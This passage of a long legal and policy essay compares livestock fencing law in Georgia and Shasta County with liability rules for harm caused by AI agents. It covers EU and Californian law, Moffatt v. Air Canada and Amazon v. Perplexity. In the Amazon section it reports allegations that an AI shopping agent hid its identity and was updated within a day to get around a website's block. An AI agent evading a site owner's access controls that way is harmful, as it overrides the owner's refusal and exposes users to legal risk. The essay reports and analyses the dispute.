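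Kantor rejects the social-control explanation for Georgia, based on his analysis of legislators' recorded votes on the laws that allowed the range to close. In other work, he finds that legislators followed the economic interests of their districts. But planters had an economic interest in cheap labour, so votes meant to secure it would look much like votes meant to reduce fencing costs.

Kantor's own figures on hunting laws, which saved nobody fencing costs, also support Sawers. In Georgia, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much counties typically differ) in a county's Black population made the legislature 11% more likely to require hunters there to get the landowner's permission and 23% more likely to impose a closed hunting season.

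Sawers's case has weaknesses too. Plantation counties grew a lot of cotton, so they probably had more to gain from cheaper fencing, which would produce some of the same geographical pattern. The timing is also less clear in Georgia than in Alabama, because Georgia's integrated government had ended before the first county could vote. Sawers accepts that race explains little in Texas, Florida or North Carolina. The 20 North Carolina counties that gained the right to close their range in 1879 were slightly whiter than the rest. Poor whites across the South also lost grazing.

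Saving on fencing and controlling labour were probably both important motives in Georgia. A planter in the Black Belt could get cheaper fencing and cheaper workers from the same law. The legislature overruled voters there much more often than elsewhere, which is the best evidence for the labour motive. A.J. Mitchell, who had been enslaved, remembered the "no fence law" decades later as "one of the lowest things they ever did".

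### Who would lose under each rule for AI agents

Georgia's stock law may have raised total output while taking a livelihood from people who had little say, or whose votes the legislature overruled, so its adoption is weak evidence that it was fair. Likewise, the fact that so many states ended up making livestock owners pay is weak evidence that the law should make AI companies pay.

Georgia's fence-in rule was hardest on some of the poorest people in the state, because they owned animals but had no land to keep them on. Whether such a rule helps weaker parties depends on who owns the animals. A fence-in rule for AI agents could make large companies pay for harm to small ones, but it would also apply to smaller deployers.

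The table shows who would probably struggle most under each rule. The entries are predictions based on how the rules work, because the Georgia evidence can't show the effects on software companies.

| Rule | Who would struggle most |
|---|---|
| Fence-in, deployer pays | Small deployers with few customers to share the cost of safeguards |
| Fence-in, developer pays | Developers of open-weight (freely downloadable) models |
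| Fence-in, user pays | Households that can't check an agent's work or afford a large claim |
| Fence-out | Small websites with no technical staff |

Suppose adequate safeguards cost a deployer $1 million a year regardless of its size. A deployer with 5 million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, while one with 10,000 would pay $100 per customer and may have to close. Safety would still improve if the surviving companies were more careful, and customers might not mind much. But the small company's owners and employees would, and so might anyone who wanted more competition among AI companies.

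Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't block those who misuse it or raise the price to cover expected claims, as a company that runs its own model can. If the developer owed damages for everything the downloaded copies did, it might stop publishing models. Some people would welcome that for safety reasons, but a legislature should decide openly whether it wants that result, rather than cause it by accident through a liability rule.

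A fence-out rule would spare both groups and put the cost on small websites. The owner of the shop that lost $12,000 to cancelled orders may never have heard of AI agents before the orders arrived, and is unlikely to have spoken at a hearing about who should pay for the harm agents cause.

Losing a business is bad for a small deployer, but none of these losses is comparable to what the stock law did to freed families in the South, who lost food and much of their power to refuse a terrible job. In both cases, though, a calculation of total gains can easily leave out the people who lose.

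Lawmakers could compensate the losers directly, by subsidising insurance for small deployers under a fence-in rule or giving small websites free defensive tools under a fence-out rule. Either would cost public money unless lawmakers taxed the winners to pay for it. Exempting small deployers from a fence-in rule would cost the government less, but then their victims would pay, and a $12,000 loss hurts a shop just as much when the agent comes from a five-person company as when it comes from a very large one.

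## Interviews with neighbours in Shasta County

Georgians fought over the stock law because they expected it to change how they lived, but in Shasta County, California, neighbours went on handling stray cattle much as before while officials changed the rule in one area after another. Ellickson went there, mostly in the summer of 1982, to find out whether real ranchers and their neighbours behaved like the ones in Coase's example.

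### Open and closed range side by side

From 1945, the county's elected Board of Supervisors could replace open range with closed range in any area it chose. By 1981 there were 28 closed areas. The Board closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain in 1973, but in February 1982 it refused to close the range around nearby Oak Run. Ellickson concentrated on the southern edge of the 1973 area, a straight eight-mile line across foothills and forest. None of the people who drew the line lived near it, so landowners on either side were probably alike except for the law that applied to them.

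Ellickson held 73 interviews, 28 of them with landowners. Of the landowners, eleven were ranchers, four were farmers and thirteen owned "ranchettes", small country plots where people might keep a few animals as a hobby. The other interviews were with people likely to know about cattle disputes, such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He checked what people told him against court files and against aerial photographs from 1973 and 1980. The photographs showed no change in land use that cast doubt on the interviews, but they were taken from too high up to show fences or animals, so the findings about fences rest mainly on what people said.

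Closing the range did not change the fences between ranches and farms. Ranchers in the grasslands and foothills almost always fenced their home ranches under either rule, and nobody fenced the mountain forests that some ranchers leased for summer grazing.

Ranchers had their own reasons to fence. Loose cattle could eat poisonous plants, be stolen or mate with a worthless bull. In 1982, a month's grazing for a cow and calf cost about $10 on fenced land and $3 on unfenced land. Many fences would probably have stood regardless of the law, so they are weak evidence that people ignored it, and the way people settled their disputes is better evidence.

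The rule's one effect was that closing an area reduced the number of loose cattle. Ranchers who used the unfenced mountains became more careful because they feared having to pay motorists who hit their animals, though they overestimated how much a closure changed that liability.

### What people got wrong about the law

Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range. He thought the landowners were unusually well informed because the area had just been through a bitter political fight over the rule.

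The neighbours knew less about what the rules said. They believed that cattle owners always had to pay for trespass damage in closed range, which is roughly right, and never had to in open range, which is wrong if the land has a lawful fence or the trespass is deliberate. The two most sophisticated open-range ranchers Ellickson interviewed didn't know that a lawful fence made any difference. A fence-out rule can't encourage people to build lawful fences if they don't know what they would gain.

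Legal specialists made different mistakes. They tended to think a cattle owner in closed range was liable only for negligence, but liability there is strict. They also knew almost nothing about which areas were closed. One insurance adjuster thought the whole county was, and a lawyer who raised livestock as a sideline named the wrong rule for their own land. The best-informed people were the animal control officer and the brand inspector, neither of whom had legal training.

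### From a phone call to a dead cow

Most residents followed an unwritten rule, or norm, that owners are responsible for what their animals do. Most of the county was open range, so this norm was stricter than the law. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle destroyed a neighbour's corn, worth less than $100, he struggled to persuade the neighbour to take his money. (The name, like most in the study, is a pseudonym.) O'Hara said he would have felt just as responsible under the other legal rule.

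A second norm was to tolerate small losses. The victim of a stray cow phoned its owner, who was supposed to apologise, fetch it promptly and thank the caller. Ranchers who found a neighbour's animal in their herd sometimes fed it for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked for payment. Most people expected their own animals to stray sooner or later, so the favours would roughly balance. They were also used to losing grass to wild deer, about 500 of which wintered on one large ranch.

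When one neighbour's animals strayed more often than the other's, the victim kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. Neighbours also dealt with each other over water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a debt over cattle could be repaid with some other favour. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to cattle belonging to Frank Ellis, who ranched on a large scale. Brennan turned down Ellis's offer of replacement hay, partly because he blamed himself for stacking his hay in the open and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

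When someone let the debts grow, neighbours complained and then gossiped. Gossip was a serious penalty for families who had lived there for generations and meant to stay. If it failed, a victim might drive the cattle somewhere very inconvenient for their owner, or threaten to kill them. Six landowners readily told Ellickson they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. One rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's persistent bull after warning a law enforcement official, who promised to have "deaf ears".

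Some victims, mostly ranchette owners with little rural experience, called county officials instead. Fewer asked for money, and fewer still hired a lawyer. In most years, nobody filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the county's ranchers couldn't recall one trespass claim by a rancher in twenty years. Many residents found it easier to justify killing a neighbour's trespassing cow after fair warning, which was a crime, than suing over the trespass, which was legal.

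### Why this reverses Coase's reasoning

According to both Coase's theory and Ellickson's interviews, a change in liability can leave the fences as they were. Coase's explanation is that the rancher and farmer bargain from their legal rights, but Ellickson found that people in Shasta County seldom invoked theirs.

Suppose a cow eats $50 of grass, and it would cost the victim $200 in time and fees to learn the law, prove the loss and collect. A legal claim wouldn't be worth making, even in closed range, where the law is on the victim's side. Phoning the cow's owner costs almost nothing, and a neighbour who cares about his reputation will respond. Ellickson concluded that the law failed to matter because transaction costs were high, whereas Coase's result requires them to be low.

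### Frank Ellis

Ellis moved to the county in about 1973 and bought a 2,500-acre ranch near Oak Run. By 1981, his hired hands were running two to three thousand cattle in an area where nearly every other rancher used fences. They drove the herd across other people's unfenced land and grazed it there for free, which Ellis wrongly believed open range allowed. At least eight ranchette owners built fences to keep his animals out.

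Ellis didn't care what the ranchette owners said about him. They reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care more about what other ranchers thought, but he didn't care about that either.

Ellis's cattle repeatedly broke through a five-strand fence belonging to one neighbour, Doug Heinz. Heinz seized three of them and fed them for three months without telling Ellis. When Ellis refused to pay for the feed, Heinz sued him for $750. Ellis countersued for more than $11,500, accusing Heinz of shooting two cows, which Heinz denied. They settled in December 1981, and Ellis's insurer paid Heinz $300 plus $100 towards his legal fees.

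By then Heinz had drawn up a petition to close 96 square miles, enough to cover all of Ellis's land, and collected 42 signatures. Residents who wanted to keep the range open collected 146, and the Cattlemen's Association added 24. The local supervisor, John Caton, had told Ellis he would support a closure unless Ellis fenced three miles of road where vehicles had hit his cattle. Ellis stalled for months but built the fence before the hearing, for perhaps $10,000. Caton then opposed the petition, and the Board rejected it unanimously.

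Ellis's banks were already seizing his cattle. As he left the county in May 1982, he ordered his men to destroy the fence.

The fence had protected motorists but not Heinz, whose land lay between it and Ellis's ranch. But the threat of a new liability rule had made Ellis build it, after gossip and complaints had failed. The law may therefore matter most for people like Ellis, who own many animals and care little about being good neighbours.

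### How far to trust the interviews

Ellickson acknowledged that his sample of 28 landowners was small and not random. He looked for people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or taken part in the political fights. They were probably older, wealthier and more settled than their neighbours, and cooperative people were more likely to talk to him. He used no standard questionnaire, and he suspected that a few people had made their own conduct sound better than it was. The county also had few crop farmers like the one in Coase's example, because only 1% of its land was used for harvested crops.

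In *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of the book that grew out of the study, the anthropologist Yngvesson doubts that ranchers and ranchette owners were equals. Ranchers had older ties to each other and to county officials. Yngvesson also points out that the evidence about gossip is anecdotal, and that poorer victims may have put up with losses because a lawsuit wasn't worth the cost. Ellickson also thought lawsuits cost too much, so they disagree partly about whether victims who stayed quiet were content or had no better option.

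Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, argues that a shortage of lawsuits doesn't show that law was irrelevant, since law also defines who owns the land. This is a fair objection to the broader claim that Shasta County had order without law, but a weaker objection to the narrower finding that neighbours handled strays the same way in open and closed range.

The historian Karsten questions even that finding in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden* (1998). By his account of Ellickson's book, neighbours in open range split the cost of new fences, while ranchers in closed range paid the whole cost of the fences they built. If so, the rule affected who paid for a fence, as Coase would have predicted, even though it didn't affect how people treated a stray cow.

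Karsten also compared Ellickson's conclusions with diaries, letters and court cases from North America, Australia and New Zealand between the 17th and early 20th centuries. In settled communities, people often behaved much as the neighbours in Shasta County did. On the frontier, where neighbours barely knew each other, they were more likely to sue or fight. In Ontario in 1842, one man shot another dead in a quarrel about cattle.

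Informal settlement of disputes worked worst between settlers and indigenous peoples, who often disagreed about who should build fences. In 1852, a New Zealand settler named Bayley asked his Māori neighbours to share the cost of a fence, and they refused. He left his wheat unprotected, injured some of the cattle that came to eat it and wouldn't compensate their owners, who then seized some of his household goods. Karsten believes that such stubbornness on both sides helped lead to war there within a decade. His collected cases can't show how often norms failed, but they suggest that norms depend on who the neighbours are.

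### Deployers, strangers and large firms

Four conditions helped Shasta County's norms work. The table compares them with two situations involving AI agents. The AI entries are based on reasoning about typical cases, not on interviews.

| Condition | Shasta County neighbours | Small shop and a stranger's agent | Two large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | For years, on many matters | Perhaps one order | Often daily |
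| Known owner | Usually, from the brand | The user perhaps, the deployer often not | Usually |
| Small losses | Usually a little grass | Sometimes ruinous | Usually small for firms of their size |
| Mutual vulnerability | Most keep animals that may stray | The shop has little the deployer needs | Each can withhold business |

The shop that lost $12,000 to cancelled orders fails nearly every test. It may know the household's name, but it has no reason to expect a favour in return, and $12,000 is too much to overlook. It could block the agent, the closest equivalent to shooting the cow, but a deployer with 5 million customers wouldn't notice, just as Ellis didn't mind what a few ranchette owners thought. Bad publicity might work better on a deployer than it did on Ellis, because a company that sells to the public needs a decent reputation, but one small shop will struggle to generate much publicity.

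*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a similar gap among AI agents, which may interact often on the open internet, but through improvised channels and with no shared norms or ways to resolve disputes. Norms might still develop. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people enforce norms largely through approval, reputation and the choice of whom to deal with, and studies whether groups of language-model agents can sustain them too. Websites already have customary ways of telling automated visitors to keep out. But a norm that agents follow among themselves may not help a shopkeeper who has no agent, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms which emerge without oversight may exclude agents that don't conform.

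A large retailer and a large deployer are much more like neighbouring ranchers. They could overlook small errors, keep track of who owes whom and threaten to stop doing business long before anyone sued. The choice between fence-in and fence-out rules might therefore matter little to them, but it would matter far more to the small shop, which has no informal way to make a deployer pay.

AI could also make the law cheaper to use. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents greatly reduce transaction costs. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how agents in markets for creative work could automatically find each other, negotiate and enforce terms, though it expects new kinds of market failure.

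If an agent could pursue the $50 grass claim for $5 instead of $200, a victim would collect in closed range but not in open range without a lawful fence, so the rule would matter even for small losses. If bargaining became just as cheap, Coase's argument would begin to apply, and the rule would again affect little except who paid.

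## Statutes and lawsuits on harm from AI agents

A small shop with no informal way to make a deployer pay has to rely on the law. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state appears to have a general statute on who bears the loss when an AI agent harms a third party. Liability depends on rules about defective products, negligence, contracts and computer trespass, most of which predate the use of AI agents.

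A few of these rules resemble fence-in, because they make the people behind the agent pay. The American rules that protect websites are closer to fence-out, since a website's owner usually recovers nothing without a barrier, a clear warning or proof of damage. But under open-range law, a farmer who put up a good three-wire fence gained a right to damages, and no set of defences reliably gives a website's owner the same right.

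### Defective products in the European Union

The closest law to a fence-in rule is Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's law on defective products, which replaces a 1985 directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market from that date. It makes clear that software counts as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, so it covers commercial AI agents.

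A manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But the victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Blackburn's cattle rule was stricter, since the farmer only had to show that the cow got in and did the damage. A manufacturer can escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a lot for AI developers, whose agents sometimes do things that nobody predicted.

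An outsider would struggle to prove a defect in an AI agent, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

The directive goes further than most laws in identifying an "owner". The manufacturer is liable first, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's product counts as a manufacturer too. If several companies are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Free open-source software that people supply outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for that product. In Axios's example of a business that builds an agent on an open model, the business would probably be the clear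 defendant.

The directive's main limit is that it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property they use only for work and any data they use for work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. The shop that lost $12,000 to cancelled orders has no claim under the directive if it is a company, and a sole trader couldn't use it to recover lost profits.

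### Carelessness and the autonomy defence

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI agent will usually have to prove negligence. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

If the shop sues the deployer over the 400 orders, the deployer can't argue in its defense that nobody told the agent to place them. It can still argue that it tested the agent properly, or that the shop was partly to blame for having no cap on orders. AB 316 therefore doesn't create strict liability and is closer to the Texas stock laws, which also require fault.

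California courts divide damages according to fault. If a jury found the shop 25% to blame and its loss was otherwise recoverable, the shop would get $9,000 of its $12,000. Under a pure fence-out rule, it would get nothing because the cap was missing.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose after the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline tried something like the autonomy defence, suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. A third party who was not a customer would have a harder time showing that the airline owed them a duty of care.

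The law of agency offers another route to liability. Derek Mobley says that employers using screening software from Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He had no contract with Workday, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue a claim that it had acted as the employers' agent. The "agent" in this theory is the company, not its software, so the theory avoids McCullagh's objection about legal personality. But it rests on discrimination statutes that cover employers' agents, and wouldn't automatically extend to an AI agent's shopping mistake.

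### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on AI agents and websites concerns Amazon's refusal to let an AI agent use its store. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. A user with an Amazon account can tell the Assistant to find a product there and buy it, which it does with the user's permission but without Amazon's.

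Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A program can identify itself with a "user-agent string", a label sent with its requests. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its Assistant, according to another law firm's summary, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Neighbours would have had similar trouble identifying a rancher's unbranded cattle.

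Amazon also tried a technical barrier. Its complaint alleges that it began blocking Comet from customers' private accounts on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the block. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint also describes two warnings to Perplexity's chief executive in September. On 31 October, Kaba (2025) wrote to Perplexity for Amazon in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, telling it to stop intruding covertly on Amazon's websites.

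Amazon sued Perplexity a few days later. It argued that trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and using legal threats to block innovation (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The suit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on who seems likely to win. She found that the user's permission was not enough if Amazon refused, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and delete customer data they had collected there. Chesney thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

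Her order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold in March while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On 4 August, three judges threw out the order.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without permission, or beyond the permission it had, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon met the $5,000 requirement in the lower court, but lost on whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer.

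The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Because only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity doesn't access it. They said the Assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

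Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons, but they distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court had found a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power Ventures' own systems had done this without going through a user's machine.

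People can also go to prison for violating the CFAA, so courts read its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that if Perplexity's conduct counted as unlawful access, shoppers who used the Assistant might be committing a crime by helping. They rejected the claim under California's statute for much the same reason as the federal one. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product.

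In terms of the livestock analogy, the court mostly decided who counts as the animal's owner, and under the CFAA it is the user. Amazon says it put up a barrier in August 2025 and the agent got through within a day. On open range, a farmer whose fence was breached like that would have had his best claim. The breach didn't help Amazon's CFAA claim, because the judges held that Perplexity had never entered.

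Rijo's article overstates the ruling by describing agent traffic as something "no statute lets them bar". The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left tort claims open. The result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose company contacts the website directly from its own servers.

That last distinction is awkward. Two agents could buy the same product with the same user's permission, and the shop wouldn't notice any difference, but perhaps only the deployer whose agent runs in the cloud would face a CFAA claim. Deployers now have a legal reason to route their agents through users' computers, which could leave more of the legal risk with users.

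### What Amazon can still do

The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A site can enforce such terms against a company that has agreed to them. In an earlier dispute, hiQ Labs won a Ninth Circuit ruling in 2022 that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not hacking. LinkedIn then won because hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

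Enforcing the terms against shoppers would be harder, because Amazon would have to sue its own customers, most of whom probably don't know they have broken a contract. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves these users. Goldman worries that websites will use contracts to put up more barriers, so that people break the law by accident during ordinary browsing. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't back a website that has made its refusal so clear.

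In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Amazon also argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, as MLex (2026) reported. This argument is surprising from a party in the landowner's position, because it amounts to Amazon calling itself the least-cost avoider, which is a reason to choose a fence-out rule. Amazon wanted the legal power to keep agents out, but it would not necessarily accept the losses when one got in.

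On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In the latest reported step, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is back with the district court, and neither side has won a final judgment. If the district court found that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

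Amazon had also started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. It had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Muse users who tried to shop at Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Among other things, Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords.

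Constantin points out that Amazon and Meta are business partners, so each can put pressure on the other outside court. Amazon can also afford engineers to detect and block agents. In practice, it is fencing Muse out at its own expense, which would be much harder for a small shop.

### Signs, barriers and proof of damage

Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels among the claims that the August ruling left open. Chattels are movable property, in this case a website's servers. When a cow walks onto a farmer's land, the farmer can claim trespass without proving damage, at least where the English rule applies. But someone who interferes with movable property usually has to pay only if the interference caused harm.

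Courts once defined harm quite broadly. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California stopped an auction-comparison company from using software to send about 100,000 requests a day to eBay's site. These were at most around 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge feared that other companies would do the same.

California's highest court took a stricter view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's workers on six occasions, and Intel complained that its staff lost time reading the emails and trying to block them. The court held that this wasn't trespass, because the emails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or stopped them from working properly. Under that rule, an AI agent could be trespassing if it sends so many requests that a shop's website crashes, but probably not if it places 400 bad orders on a working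 website, however much money the shop loses.

The CFAA has a similar limit. Its definition of loss covers costs such as investigating an intrusion and restoring data, along with revenue the victim loses when its service is interrupted. Even if a court decided that someone had unlawfully accessed the shop's website, the $12,000 lost to cancelled orders might not count towards the $5,000 minimum.

Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away. Ignoring this file is not in itself unlawful in the United States. RFC 9309 (2022), the technical standard for robots.txt, states that the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had bypassed a technical lock by ignoring robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off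 the grass.

A refusal in robots.txt can still be useful as evidence, because a deployer who knew about it will find it harder to argue that the website's owner had agreed to the visit. But the owner needs other legal grounds to sue.

European copyright law gives such refusals more legal force. Under a 2019 directive, companies may generally copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the owner can do this in a machine-readable form. A robots.txt refusal may therefore make the copying unlawful, though it isn't settled which formats count. The directive doesn't help a shop with 400 unwanted orders, because placing an order isn't data mining.

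The part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 that Ziff Davis relied on is probably the closest American equivalent to a lawful fence. If an owner puts an effective lock on copyrighted material, anyone who breaks it can owe $200 to $2,500 each time, and the owner doesn't have to prove how much money it lost. This might cover an agent that gets into a newspaper's paid archive. It wouldn't cover an agent's mistaken order, since the law protects copyrighted works and not a shop's revenue.

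### What the small shop could recover

Negligence looks like the shop's best claim apart from contract, but American courts often refuse to compensate people when carelessness costs them only money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court held that local businesses couldn't recover in negligence for the income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. Judges worry that such claims have no natural limit, because a single accident can cost a huge number of people a little money each. A farmer whose corn is trampled doesn't face this obstacle, because the corn is property.

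The shop has a better argument than the businesses near the gas leak, because the agent dealt with the shop directly. California courts make exceptions when the two sides have a special relationship. In 1979, they let an airport restaurant sue a builder over business lost to the builder's delays, although the two had no contract. It isn't clear whether an order from an AI agent would create such a relationship.

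The table applies the main rules to the shop's $12,000 loss. The entries are estimates of how courts would probably decide, since no reported case has the same facts.

| Claim | Who might have to pay | Main obstacle for the shop | Closest livestock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The manufacturer | The shop is a business and lost only money | Fence-in, except that the victim must prove a defect |
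| Negligence, including under AB 316 | Whoever was careless | Courts may not compensate purely financial loss | A mixture, like the Texas stock laws |
| CFAA | Perhaps the user | Ordering from a shop that is open to the public isn't hacking | Fence-out, with a narrow idea of damage |
| Trespass to chattels | The user or the deployer | The server kept working | Harsher than fence-out |
| Contract | The household | The shop's terms must bind the household | Neither |

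Unless the contract claim succeeds, the shop will probably bear most or all of the loss. An hourly cap on orders would have prevented much of the harm. If the agent had gotten around the cap, the shop could more easily show that it had been careful, but its legal position would be only slightly better because it would still have lost only money. Current American law is therefore worse for this shop than open range was for a farmer with a good fence.

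### Safety reports and fines

Much of the new law on AI doesn't provide compensation for harm. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. If a developer breaks these rules, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the money doesn't go to anyone the AI has harmed.

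A law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents might prevent some accidents, and a published plan could give a victim's lawyer something to compare the company's conduct with. But a developer can publish its plan, report every incident on time and still owe the victim nothing. Laws that require audits have the same gap. A comparable livestock rule would make ranchers tell the county how they maintain their fences, without deciding who pays when cattle eat a neighbor's corn.

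### Brussels, Washington and the states

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who have to prove fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would also have let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, so the directive would not have imposed strict liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

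Claims outside the product directive therefore depend on each country's own law. French law in principle allows victims of carelessness to recover purely financial losses, while German law usually doesn't. A shop in Strasbourg might recover its $12,000 when one across the Rhine in Kehl could not. A Kansas farmer's rights could similarly depend on which county he farmed in.

Members of the US Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system for a client, if the developer publishes certain information about the system. This would move the cost from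 the developer to the professional. It is not exactly a fence-out rule, because the client could still sue the professional. Neither bill has become law.

There is also a dispute over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, including ones on civil liability. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by early December 2026.

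AB 316 would be an obvious target for a federal override because it applies only to AI. Ordinary negligence law would be safer, since the House's ban made an exception for general laws that treat AI like other technology. An override with that exception would remove states' AI-specific rules but leave most victims with the negligence claims they already had. A broader override that also blocked negligence claims would be a liability shield, and it would be harsher on victims than fence-out unless Congress gave them another way to recover.

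The case for one national liability rule is stronger for AI agents than it was for cattle, because agents cross state lines far more often than cows crossed county lines. Letting counties choose their fence rules is therefore an imperfect precedent for leaving agent liability to the states. A national rule must specify who is liable. If a federal law cancelled the states' liability rules without replacing them, deployers and websites could each expect the other to take precautions, much as Justice Brewer feared for fences in Kansas.

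## Measurements of websites' defences and agents' safeguards

Making websites or deployers take precautions helps only if effective ones exist. A farmer on open range could buy wire that kept out nearly every cow. Website owners can publish a request in robots.txt, install blocking software or make visitors log in, and deployers can try to stop their agents from misbehaving. Researchers have measured some aspects of both the websites' defences and the agents' safeguards, mostly since 2024.

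Several kinds of AI program visit websites, and a shop may want some of them and not others. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, copy pages in bulk so that a developer can train models on them. Search crawlers index pages so that a chatbot can find them later. Fetchers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, load a page to answer a question someone has just asked. Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Assistant, click and type for a user and can buy things. A browser agent could place 400 orders at a small shop, but most of the measurements cover crawlers and fetchers, which mainly read pages.

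### Asking programs to stay out

Robots.txt, which dates from 1994, is a file in which a site's owner lists programs by name and the pages each should avoid. A shop could allow Google's search crawler and ask GPTBot to stay away from the whole site. Hingle and Knodel (2025) point out in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* that the file was never meant to be a security tool or a legal framework.

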